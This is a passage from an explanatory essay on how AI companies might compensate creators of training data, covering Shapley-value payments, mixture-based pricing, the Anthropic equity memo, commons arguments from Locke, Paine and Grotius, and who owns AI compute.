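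But the rule takes a lot of computation to apply. Two archives can be added in two orders, ten archives in 3,628,800, and for the books in the Anthropic settlement the number of orders has about two and a half million digits. In principle, every step in every order requires training another model. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a random sample of orders, and Bax shows that the exact answer can be computed more quickly for some ways of using data.

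*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) notes that a contributor can also game the Shapley value by copying data. If the first archive enters a duplicate of itself under another name, there are now three contributors, and the two copies together receive about 4.67 of the 8 while the honest archive drops to 3.33. A variant called the Owen value, which Bax uses for people who supply many samples, treats everything from one contributor as a block. This brings the first archive back to 4 if the payer knows that both names belong to it.

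The Shapley formula divides the money among a given set of contributors, so we must first decide whom to count, which is the most important choice. If we count only the archives, each gets 4. If we add the company, whose chips and engineers are needed to produce a model from the archives, its Shapley value is about 4.67 and each archive's falls to 1.67.

### One more document

Modern models learn from far more than two archives. They improve with more data along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law, in which each equal gain takes more data than the last. Suppose, using invented but typical numbers, that every doubling of the data removes 20 per cent of the errors that more data could remove. A model that makes 100 such errors with one trillion words then makes 80 with two trillion, 64 with four and 51 with eight. The first extra trillion words remove 20 errors, while the last four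 trillion remove only 13. A speaker in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes the same pattern in current models, which take in more and more information for smaller and smaller improvements.

A single document adds very little to a model, and most of what a model could learn from it is already in other documents. Suppose that one billion similar documents, each by a different writer, produce a model worth $1 billion, and that ten per cent more documents would raise its value by one per cent. If one writer withdraws a document, the company loses about ten cents. Paying every writer ten cents would cost $100 million, a tenth of the model's value. The Shapley value assigns each writer a dollar, because it divides the model's full value among the writers and their documents are alike.

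OpenAI used this fact in its reply to a lawsuit by *The New York Times*. As Botero Arcila recounts, it said that no single source contributes meaningfully to the training of its models. Even if this is true of each source, including a large newspaper, all of them together do contribute meaningfully. The astronomer Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that the training materials account for most of a model's value. He relies on an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that the materials would be the largest cost of making a major model if companies had to pay for them.

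That estimate measures what the writing would cost to produce, and things can cost far more to produce than they are worth to a buyer. A model is worth nothing without training data, but the same is true of chips. Its value comes from combining a huge number of texts with a great deal of computing, and it is hard to attribute more than a trace of that value to any one person's contribution.

### Paying by recipe

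In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez accept that pricing each document is impractical and propose using two sets of numbers that companies already produce. One is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer blends different kinds of text. If the developer gives journalism more weight than social media comments, the weights show how much more it values journalism, and so how to divide payment between them. The other is the scaling law, which, with some economic theory, indicates how much of a model's value comes from data and therefore how much there is to divide.

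In a hypothetical case, a model earns $10 billion, and the scaling law implies that ten per cent more data would raise earnings by one per cent. Data then gets a tenth of the earnings, or $1 billion, under the textbook view that an input's share depends on how much a little more of it would add. The developer had 100 billion words of journalism and 900 billion words of comments, but drew half of the training text from each. Journalism and comments therefore get $500 million each, and a word of journalism earns nine times as much as a word of comment. A reporter gets $5 for a thousand-word article, while someone who has written a thousand fifty-word comments gets about $28 for all of them.

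A company could make these payments and calculate them without retraining a model. They also answer the common objection that valuing data would cost more than the data is worth. But the proposal sets prices for categories of data, so someone would still have to divide the journalism money among journalists, and dividing it by word count would reward padding. The developer also controls both inputs to the calculation. Once the mixture determines the bill, the developer has a reason to report a mixture that favours the suppliers it can pay least, so outsiders would need to audit the training records.

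The law professor Sag raises a related objection to schemes modelled on ASCAP, the American society that collects royalties for songwriters. ASCAP can find out which songs a radio station played, but there is no reliable way to trace which works shaped a chatbot's answer. Sag expects such a scheme to pay mainly large rights holders. The objection has less force against Parallel, whose service pays when an agent uses a source, because that use can be recorded. It has some force against Weyl and Castro Fernandez, because their method doesn't trace individual works either. But they want a price that encourages people to keep producing good writing, and setting one requires less precision than deciding what each author deserves.

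Even a good rule for dividing AI revenue among creators may not protect them from losing sales to the AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators of different quality who supply data in return for a share of AI revenue. The weaker creator loses all direct sales to the AI. If the better one contributes three times as much quality and their joint share is $100, paying by quality instead of equally changes the split from $50 each to $75 and $25. Prices, the platform's profit and the weaker creator's lost sales stay the same.

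### The Anthropic memo

Weyl and Castro Fernandez say that industry leaders have known since at least 2021 of cheap ways to value data, and they cite documents from Anthropic. The main one is an internal memo, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", written within months of the company's founding. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which ended in the settlement over pirated books.

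RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) recounts a memo whose author thought that large AI companies were using the work of many scattered people, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that work obsolete. The author proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which data producers hold equity in proportion to what they contribute. Firms would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and the practice would then become a norm and eventually a legal right. The memo calls the result "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age."

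RadicalxChange first credited the memo to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but later said that the author is unknown and that Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. Jones compared the economics to farming and forestry, where many small producers supply an essential input and market rules keep any one buyer from taking all the value. Amodei worried that the arrangement might not emerge because of "collective action problems or blunt government action".

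Equity has a clear advantage over a fee if the model eventually replaces the illustrators it learned from, because their shares could still pay a dividend after their wages stop. But companies replace their models often, and a stake in last year's model may soon be worth little unless it carries over to the next one. Equity also doesn't solve the problem of measurement, since someone has to work out what "in proportion" means before issuing any shares.

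No AI company has adopted or publicly proposed the idea, according to RadicalxChange, which blames competition. A company that gave away a tenth of its profits would be at a disadvantage against rivals that train on the same text for free. This explains why a sympathetic company might not act alone, but not why none has asked for a law that would bind all of them.

### Low value or weak bargaining

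A year of someone's data may sell for only the price of a few lunches. RadicalxChange argues that this price reflects bargaining power rather than the data's value. A few rich companies face hundreds of millions of people, each trying to sell something that the company probably already has.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) finds that only 7 of 24 major data deals pay the original creators. Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists got nothing from those companies' deals, while journalists at *Le Monde* secured a quarter of the proceeds because their unions had leverage. The gap between the two groups of journalists seems unlikely to reflect the value of their work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examines 73 public deals and finds that most of the value goes to companies that aggregate data, and that documented royalties to creators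 round to zero.

Buyers of training data also know more about its value than sellers do, whereas in most markets the seller knows more. An AI developer can run small training experiments to measure what a data set adds to a model, which the data's owner can hardly do. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, use a formal model to show how better-informed buyers can use this advantage to keep money that would otherwise go to the data's creators. Underpaying may later hurt the buyers too. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* studies the market for annotators, who label and rate data by hand, and finds that exploitative prices drive out the best annotators and make the models worse.

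But bargaining can't raise a price above what the buyer would lose by walking away. In the example with a billion documents, that limit is ten cents for a single writer, but it rises when writers act together. If the same curve holds at every size, withdrawing half the documents would cost the company about $67 million, or 13 cents for each document withdrawn. Withdrawing 99 per cent would cost it about 37 cents each. The loss reaches a dollar per document, which adds up to the whole value of the model, only if every writer joins.

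The reply is right that data is worth more than its current price, but wrong if it means that a fair market would make individual contributors rich. The extra value belongs to large combinations of people, so no individual can sell it. Quartz (2026) similarly contrasts News Corp, which can use its archives and lawyers to negotiate, with a person's listening history, which has no comparable power "unless pooled". Some groups need fewer members than others to bargain effectively. The speakers of a small language who hold nearly all the recordings of it can demand a good price because the company has no other source, while even a million organised writers of English product reviews can't.

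New data may also sell for more than old data. He and colleagues find that data is a cheap commodity for models of modest ability but a bottleneck at the frontier, and Quartz cites a projection that developers will use up the public stock of human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Higher prices would help people who still have data to sell. Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue that a market for future content would serve creators better than payouts for past copying. Such a market would do little, however, for someone whose life's work is already in the training set and who has little left to withhold.

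### Two hundred and three rupees

A government could skip the valuation, tax the digital economy and pay everyone the same amount. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate the payment for India. They put the country's gross value added, a measure of output, at about 247 trillion rupees in 2022–23 and the digital economy's share at 11.74 per cent, or about 29 trillion. A one per cent levy on that share would raise 290 billion rupees. Divided among 1.43 billion residents, this comes to about 203 rupees a year each, or 17 a month. PM-KISAN, a cash programme, pays each household it covers 500 rupees a month.

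The calculation is a useful check on hopes for a large "data dividend", but it doesn't measure what Indians' data is worth. The levy falls on the whole digital economy, not just AI companies, and its rate is illustrative. A five per cent rate would give everyone about 1,015 rupees without making anyone's data more valuable.

The payment also needs a different justification from the one we started with, because it doesn't compensate people for the data they made. A novelist in Kolkata whose books trained a dozen models gets 203 rupees, and so does a farmer who has never been online, while a Bangladeshi programmer with ten thousand answers on Stack Overflow gets nothing.

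## Training data as a commons taken into private hands

One argument for paying the farmer as much as the novelist is that the digitised record of human culture is a commons, and that AI companies have enclosed it much as English landowners fenced off village pastures. The companies would then owe something to everyone who shared the commons, including the farmer. Philosophers developed most of this argument for land, and whether it also applies to training data depends on how similar texts are to land.

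### Ten fields and eleven families

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke asked how one person could come to own part of an earth that God had given to everybody. He answered that people own their labour. Someone who gathers apples from a wild tree mixes her labour with them, which makes them hers without anyone else's consent. Locke added the condition, which philosophers now call the Lockean proviso, that she must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

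Nozick doubted that mixing your labor with something makes it yours. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. He kept Locke's proviso but weakened it, because a strict reading seemed to rule out property altogether. Suppose a valley has ten fields and eleven families that each want one. Whoever takes the tenth field leaves none for the eleventh family, so no one may take it. But then whoever took the ninth left the next family with no field it was allowed to take, so the ninth wasn't rightfully acquired either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier field, back to the first.

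Nozick therefore ignores the lost chance to acquire a field. He asks only whether people who can no longer use the land freely are worse off than if nobody had owned it. Suppose the eleventh family used to gather 30 sacks of food a year on open land, and now earns 40 as hired hands. Under his test it has no complaint, even if every landowning family gets 200. If its income had fallen to 25, the owners could have compensated it by giving it 5 more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with land that nobody owns, when the family might have had 100 sacks if the valley had farmed the land jointly.

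Thomas Paine was more demanding. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797) he called the uncultivated earth "the common property of the human race", and held that a farmer who improves a field owns only the improvement. If the field would rent for £20 wild and £100 drained and ploughed, the farmer may keep £80 and owes a ground rent of £20. Since nobody could calculate this for every field, Paine proposed to let farmers keep their land and to tax inheritances by at least a tenth. The tax would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. The rich would receive it too, because the money replaced an inheritance that had been theirs as much as anyone's.

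### The argument for AI

Furendal applies Paine's reasoning to training data. He thinks it succeeds where individual licences fail, because nobody has to price one person's clicks. We can set out his argument in four steps.

1. People made the training data together, over many generations, and hardly anyone's part is worth much alone. It is therefore best to regard the data as a collective resource, a "digital commons".
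2. AI companies have enclosed this commons, and the value of their models comes from doing so.
3. Those who enclose a commons owe compensation to the people who held it in common.
4. AI companies should therefore share the benefits of their technology widely, including with people who never wrote a word of the training data.

The first step needs more support, because the fact that nobody can claim the data alone doesn't show that everyone owns it together. Sandel made the same point about talents. Furendal supports the step by arguing that every generation builds on what earlier ones left behind, and that even the engineers who devised the algorithms relied on this inheritance. He quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who describes the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using "what we have collectively received".

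But nobody made the earth, whereas people made the training data, and many of them are alive and want royalties. Rutkowski's pictures, for example, belong to him. The first step is much more plausible for things without a living owner, such as old books, folk tales, grammar and common knowledge, and for work that people deliberately gave away. Paine's second argument may suit these cases better than his argument about land. He thought that whatever people earn beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back.

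The third step has the opposite problem, because it applies to too many people. A novelist who grew up reading library books also turns the commons into private income. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup similarly compared AI training to a reader who memorises the modern classics and then blends their best writing. Williams, the astronomer who writes about the scientific commons, accepts that a film about Sherlock Holmes also exploits the commons, but answers that only AI can do it on an industrial scale.

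The novelist may owe nothing because she publishes her novel, which gives other people something new to read and learn from. A company that keeps its weights secret returns much less. This is a better explanation than scale, which might account for why the company owes more than she does but not why she owes nothing. On this view, what a developer owes depends heavily on whether it publishes its model, although the weights come from the same commons either way.

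### A power station on a river

Furendal himself raises the most serious objection, which is that a company that copies a web page leaves it in place for other companies to copy. Developers also add labour by cleaning and labelling the data and paying people to rate a model's answers. This makes them like a firm that builds a hydroelectric station on a river and owns the electricity, while the water flows on to anyone who wants to build another station.

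Locke would probably have agreed that copying text does not injure others. He wrote that nobody could feel injured by another man's drinking, even a good draught, if he had a whole river of the same water left. Copying takes even less from others than drinking does, because all of the text remains.

The objection is even stronger on Nozick's version of the proviso. He says that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals anyone can buy may refuse to sell it, because he hasn't made the chemicals scarce. A secret model trained on public text looks a lot like that drug. Nozick also doesn't count harm from competition as a violation of the proviso. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is harmed by competition, but she can still look at and learn from the same pictures as before. She may deserve help for reasons other than the proviso.

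The comparison with a river fails when one company holds the only usable copy of the data. *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons* (2026), a policy brief from the Indian non-profit IT for Change, describes governments working with companies to digitise libraries and archives and turn them into language data sets. The results are rarely open to the public, although the material came from public collections. If a company scans the fragile court records of a small language and keeps the scans, and the archive then locks the originals away, the next developer has no copy to use. The brief also describes farming platforms that train models on farmers' data and sell access back to them by subscription. These are much better examples of enclosure than copying a public web page, but they cover only a small part of what models learn from.

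### The one-off opportunity

Furendal replies that the first companies took an opportunity that will not return. They started when the internet was full of good human writing that cost almost nothing to collect. Later developers will find the best sources used up or closed, and the rest of the web full of machine-generated text.

Even if he is right about this, the reply depends on the strict version of Locke's proviso, which counts losing the chance to acquire something as a loss. Nozick doesn't count it, because doing so would make claiming the first field in the valley as illegitimate as claiming the last.

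The evidence that the opportunity has gone is mixed. Some sources have closed or now charge for access, as Stack Overflow does. IT for Change reports that artists are withdrawing work from public view or using tools that restrict access to it, and warns that attempts to keep AI companies out are creating new enclosures. A rich company can buy a licence that a university can't afford. But Williams notes that rival developers all reuse the same basic collections of public data, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. A company founded this year can still download much of what its competitors started with. Developers are spending more on proprietary data, so the newest material is harder to get, but much of it was never in the commons.

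In 2024, Furendal also relied on research suggesting that synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training other models, could lead to "model collapse", in which errors accumulate from one model to the next. If so, nobody could replace the human writing that the first companies had used.

Suppose one document in a thousand contains a certain dialect word. A model learns from these documents and writes a thousand new ones, using the word at the same rate on average. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the new documents contains it. In that case, a successor trained only on the new documents would never learn the word, and neither would any later model trained only on the successor's output.

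Model collapse is a real danger when each model learns only from the output of the one before it, but developers can keep the old documents. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors stayed within limits when they added synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Developers can also discard bad examples, for instance by running generated programs to see whether they work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 selected examples, most of them written by its larger model R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming. Williams, who is unsympathetic to the industry, credits AI in 2026 with a "staggering array of cutting-edge mathematical results". Model collapse has not stopped progress, so this part of Furendal's reply fails.

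Synthetic data may offer another way to rescue the argument. The companies with the best models can generate the best synthetic data and keep it for themselves. Furendal suggests in a footnote that if the original data belonged to everyone, then the data that models generate from it arguably should too. This would give latecomers a claim on a resource that really is hard for them to obtain. But the claim depends on the first step of his argument, so it can't support that step.

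### Servers and newsrooms

Furendal's last reply is that AI damages the process by which people add to the commons. Language models write well partly because they learned from journalists who were paid to write well. If readers get their news from a chatbot, the journalists' employers lose the income that paid for the articles, which undermines a source of writing that AI depends on.

Any number of people can read a Wikipedia article without using it up, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity. IT for Change cites reports from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that scraping has increased the load on its servers. In April 2025 the foundation attributed about 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic to bots, though bots accounted for only about 35 per cent of page views. In October it reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. Donations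 pay for the servers, and a reader who sees only an AI summary is less likely to donate or become an editor.

Artists' incomes are harder to assess. IT for Change cites a Society of Authors survey in which a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI, and a forecast that music and audiovisual creators will lose a total of 22 billion euros by 2028. The survey relies on members' own reports, and an international association of royalty-collecting societies commissioned the forecast, so neither is a neutral measurement. Both are consistent with newspapers' reports of falling traffic.

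This complaint is about wearing out a shared resource, whereas the original one was about taking it. A spammer who fills Wikipedia with generated text does this damage without training a model, and a company that trained a model on Wikipedia to help chemists design batteries may do very little of it. A charge for the damage should therefore depend on how much load a company puts on the servers and how many readers it diverts. The argument doesn't justify giving the public a fixed share of the company's profits.

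### English villages and scientific papers

Williams argued in October 2026 that "enclosure" is the right word for this. In preindustrial England, a local lord owned the common land, and villagers had rights to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood there. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners turned most of this land into private fields behind hedges and ditches. Williams admitted that the villagers were desperately poor before enclosure, and that some communities agreed to it in the hope of becoming richer, but he sided with historians who regard enclosure as theft.

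Enclosure took the villagers' rights to use land they had never owned. Someone who loses access through an enclosure today can likewise complain about that loss without first proving ownership.

Williams counts scientists as commoners too, because they choose their own problems, draw on a shared literature and add their results to it. He draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who called this way of working "peer production" and showed how volunteers used it to write the Linux operating system. Every such system needs people to check contributions, as Wikipedia's editors and journal referees do.

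Generated text is now overwhelming these people. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. ArXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before publication, changed its rules after receiving large numbers of poor review articles in computer science. In October 2026 it also limited how often people may submit. Williams also cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. When checking takes longer than writing, honest papers are delayed and the checkers may give up.

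Williams concedes that "in a limited view" the existing commons is untouched, because AI companies build new models and don't seize old papers. He still calls what they do theft, and points out that the companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars while the people who built the commons have received a few billion at most. That gap in income doesn't show that anyone lost access to a paper. He also considers the reply that AI firms resemble fertiliser companies, which sell farmers something useful. He objects that research is mostly not done for profit, whereas the sellers want to make fortunes, but companies that sell microscopes want to make fortunes too.

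Williams's better argument is that the reason to enclose culture existed long before the means. Landowners, by contrast, had always had power over villagers, and enclosed the land when capitalism gave them a reason to. AI companies can turn all of human writing into one product, which no publisher could do, so it is more urgent to decide on what terms they may do it.

### A category error

IT for Change disagrees with strengthening copyright to stop companies from misusing shared culture. It quotes the lawyer Akshat Agrawal's suggestion that using copyright to deal with AI may be a "category error". Copyright protects an author whose book was expensive to write and is cheap to copy. A model learns patterns from millions of works and mostly produces new ones cheaply instead of selling copies, so a court looking for a copied passage will often find none, even when the author is losing readers.

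Copyright also leaves out much of what the models learned from. Government records, old manuscripts, oral traditions and everyday conversation have no author who could sue. A law that compensated every copyright holder in full would pay nothing for these, and might lead publishers to restrict access to more of the rest.

The brief also argues that intellectual property law helps companies enclose the commons in two ways. Exceptions such as fair use let companies take material from it, and trade secrets and patents then let them exclude others from what they make with it. Trade secrets are especially useful because, unlike copyrights and patents, they have no expiry date.

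Calling the use of copyright here a "category error" is probably too strong. In 2025 two American judges disagreed about whether copyright covers the harm that most worries artists, which is competition from new works. Judge Alsup thought it did not. Judge Chhabria, in the case against Meta, observed that a flood of competing works could discourage people from writing, even if none of them resembled the originals. If higher courts follow Chhabria, copyright will cover some of the damage, though it still won't protect a village's songs.

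IT for Change prefers a levy, an idea it takes from Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future. Companies would pay a share of their revenue from commercial AI services trained on publicly available data. At a hypothetical rate of 2 per cent, a service with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay $1 billion a year. The money would support journalism, cultural funds, open knowledge platforms, research and public AI projects.

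The proposed fund avoids the problem of tracing individual works, and it fits the evidence of damage to the commons well because much of the money would go to those who look after it. It fits Paine's argument much less well, since an Indian farmer might benefit from a better encyclopedia but would receive no inheritance. The brief also doesn't specify who would run the fund or how they would choose the recipients.

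### Patterns and the freedom of the sea

Furendal compares culture to common land, and the main objection to his argument rests on comparing culture to a river. Risse (2021), in *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, distrusts such comparisons. He notes that people have likened data to oil, intellectual property, salvage, labour and parts of a person because we already have rules about who owns those things. He proposes that we regard data as patterns that people generate collectively, and then work out afresh who should own them.

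A legal dispute in Seattle illustrates his point. The ride company Lyft had to give the city quarterly reports on how many rides it provided and the postal districts where they began and ended, and it claimed that the reports were trade secrets. The reports might show whether some neighbourhoods get worse service. That information depends on thousands of people's trips. One woman's trip to the dentist adds almost nothing to it, and she couldn't sell it. According to IT for Change, Washington's Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the city could withhold the reports only if releasing them was clearly against the public interest and would do substantial, irreparable harm.

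This gives Risse an answer to people who say that data can't be worth sharing because each person's data are worth so little. The value is in patterns across many people's data, and those patterns never belonged to any one person. It also gives him an answer to those who would let everyone own and sell their own data, because data about one person usually reveal something about others. A woman who sells the results of her genetic test is also selling information about her brother.

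In *Data as Social Facts*, Risse (2023) draws on Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who published *The Free Sea* in 1609, to work out who owns the patterns. Portugal and Spain claimed the right to keep others from trading along the routes they had discovered. Katz (2018) explains in *Data governance in a digital age* that the Dutch replied that one ship's use of the sea leaves no less of it for the next. Grotius compared a nation that closed the sea to someone who stopped others from taking "a light from his torch". He also thought the sea was too vast for anyone to occupy. From this, Risse develops an account in which people collectively own the patterns they collectively generate. He means ownership in the moral sense, so a company could violate it without breaking any law.

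The sea is a better comparison for data than Paine's fields, because it doesn't assume that using a resource leaves less of it for others. Grotius treats non-rivalry as a reason to keep a resource open, while AI companies cite it as a reason they owe nothing. Both can be right, since a company may be free to learn from a pattern but have no right to stop others from learning from it.

A model trained on common data is less clearly common property itself. Grotius let fishermen keep the fish they caught, and a surveyor who maps a coastline owns her map but gains no right over the coast. Everyone should have access to the weights if they are like the coast, but the company may keep them if they are like the map, provided that others can make maps too. The weights record patterns that people generated together, but they exist only because a company paid for a great deal of computing, so they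 seem closer to the map.

Grotius also argued that nobody owns the open sea, which differs from saying that everybody does. If nobody owns it, nobody can charge ships for using it. A group that collectively owns the patterns could set rules for using them, and perhaps charge. Risse's conclusion therefore gives people more rights than Grotius's premises do, and the extra rights have to come from the fact that people generated the patterns but not the sea.

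Grotius also assumed that no amount of fishing could empty the sea. Industrial fishing proved him wrong, and coastal states now control fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Freely available text may be going through a similar change. Open access worked well when the visitors were people with browsers, but crawlers have made rules necessary.

### A debt without a named creditor

If all this is right, a company may have to keep open what it learned from, for instance by sharing the only scans of an archive, or pay for the damage it does to sites like Wikipedia. Free software already uses a version of the first remedy. The GNU General Public License, which Williams describes, lets anyone use a program but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A similar rule for AI might require developers to publish their weights. This would cost them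 a lot of income and might be a bad idea for dangerous models, but it wouldn't transfer ownership of the company.

Paine's larger debt, a payment owed to everyone, depends on the disputed premise that culture originally belonged to everyone. Even if that premise holds, Furendal accepts that a basic income or a grant at 21 might settle the debt. A citizen's claim to shares in the company, or to a vote on what it builds, would require a different argument.

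These arguments also don't establish who should be paid. Paine's justification applied to the whole human race, but his fund was national. Locke wrote that an English village commons was common to the people of a country or parish, not to all mankind, because their own laws had left it that way. Wikipedia is rather like that parish, since it has rules and editors who enforce them. *Data commons* (van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) defines a data commons as a community that governs data collectively. Most of the web has no such community, so it isn't a commons by that definition.

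People who want to pay the debt have given different answers about who is owed. Catholic teaching holds that created goods are meant for everyone, while others have proposed a public trust to hold training data. The same money can't go to both a fund for Wikipedia's editors and a fund for all of humanity. The first would be easier to defend with evidence of damage, and the second would be closer to Paine's view.

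## Computing power and trained models as shared assets

Arguments about the cultural commons don't support a collective claim to chips, because nobody's folk tales or forum answers went into making them. Engineers designed the chips, a factory made them, and a company paid for them. Compute is also rival and excludable, unlike public web text, so claiming part of it for a group means taking something from whoever bought it, which needs a justification that applies to the chips themselves.

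### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

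*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives different figures, with the United States controlling about 75 per cent of AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025, which goes by location rather than owner. Epoch AI's method would class a Microsoft data centre in Ireland as European, while a count by owner would class it as American.

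The two counts also differ in how much they cover. The memo shows about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in the whole United States, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI now attributes to Google, so all of these percentages are rough. The location figures better show which government could tax or regulate the chips, and the ownership figures better show which companies decide who may use them.

The best-known AI developers rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million, but both own very little hardware. They rent from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.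 People who demand a share of "OpenAI's compute" are therefore mostly demanding hardware that belongs to Microsoft and other cloud companies.

### What taxpayers paid for

Public money paid for a lot of early computing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) describes how American defence agencies supported some of the first supercomputers. Many governments now also give tax breaks to data centres.

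What the public can claim in return for funding research depends on the terms of the funding. An aunt who pays her nephew's university fees doesn't own part of his salary, although she could have lent him the money instead. Most research grants are like her gift. The government paid for knowledge and got it, and anyone, including the companies that now make chips, could then use what the researchers published.

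Suppose a state puts $1 billion into a data centre that costs $10 billion. If it bought shares at the same price as the other investors, it owns a tenth. If it instead waived $1 billion in taxes because the company promised jobs, it is entitled to the jobs, but it can't turn the waiver into shares after the data centre proves profitable. The next time it offers a subsidy, it can ask for more, such as a tenth of the computing time for its universities. Public spending therefore justifies public ownership when it bought the asset, while a subsidy entitles the public only to the conditions attached to it. RadicalxChange therefore thinks the case for a public stake is strongest in countries that are building their own AI with public money, because taxpayers there are already the investors.

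### Land, water and electricity

Paine's ground rent suits data centres better than training data, because data centres occupy land. They also need water for cooling and a lot of electricity. OpenAI reported that its compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI says would power about 1.5 million average American homes.

But the rent may be small. Suppose the bare site, with its rights to water and a grid connection, would rent for $20 million a year, and the data centre on it brings in $2 billion a year. By Paine's reasoning, the company owes the $20 million and keeps the rest, because the building and the chips are its improvements. If the data centre also requires $300 million of new power lines, the company should pay for those too, so that households don't. After making both payments, the company would still own all the chips.

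It would also owe the money to the people who share a river and a power grid with a data centre. On this basis, a family next to a data centre in Texas has a stronger claim than a family in New York, and a family in Kenya has none unless we count the effect on the climate.

Local people can often get more than the rent, because they can refuse permission to build. The Carnegie Endowment lists permitting rules and political opposition among the tightening constraints on American projects. A town might demand a new school or even shares in return for permission, but it would gain these by bargaining, which doesn't require any prior claim to the computing power.

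### Depending on a few owners

Most countries will never own much compute, so they face what Abecassis and colleagues describe as a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese models risks having its data copied, its service degraded or its access cut off, but one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily.

This is a good reason for a right to fair access, and even Nozick would accept something like it. He wrote that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up after he acquired it, though he still owns it. Similarly, a town with one bakery needs bread at a fair price but doesn't need to own the bakery.

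If a country's AI supplier has to obey a foreign government, a contract may not protect the country if that government orders a cut-off. This is a reason for the country to build or buy its own system, but it doesn't show that the supplier's system already belonged to it. Abecassis and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion, proposing that middle-sized countries pool their resources and train a model of their own.

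Compute is also probably not much like a waterhole. Four of the five largest owners, all except Meta, rent out part of their compute, and they compete with one another and with smaller firms for customers. SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. A university can rent chips from any of several companies, and its usual difficulty is affording enough of them. Its claim then rests on need or on the value of its research, and the natural remedy is a grant.

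### Railways and utilities

In 1912 the United States Supreme Court decided a case about a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, where trains crossed the Mississippi. Other railways could hardly pass through the city without using them. The Court required the group to let any other railway use the terminals on reasonable terms, or become a joint owner on the same terms as the existing members. Only railways that paid their part of the cost could become joint owners, and passengers and the city got no shares.

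*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes a Chinese programme that links data centres and supercomputers across the country so that researchers can buy computing much as they buy electricity. A utility typically has to serve every customer who pays, without favouritism, at prices a regulator approves. Most Americans buy their electricity from privately owned companies under such rules. So even if compute should be a utility, it doesn't follow that the public should own it.

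Governments usually impose these rules because competition works badly for pipes and tracks. A second set of water pipes under the same street would waste money, so one company ends up with all the customers. Data centres are different because someone in Ohio can use chips in Oregon as easily as chips next door.

The comparison with a utility might work better for models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs over $100 million to train but little to provide to each additional user, which could leave the market to one or two companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, think the leading models are practically commodities, because they behave so similarly and free competitors are only months behind. So far the market looks more like the one Schneier and Sanders describe. If one developer pulled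 far ahead and stayed there, the argument for treating its model as a utility would be much stronger, although it would still be an argument about prices and access.

### How governments hand out compute

Davies and Vipra find that most government programmes that provide access to compute mainly serve researchers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource combines government supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Researchers, teachers, students, non-profit organisations and some small businesses can apply. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the resource provides about as much computing power as 5,000 H100 chips, or a thousandth of what Google owns.

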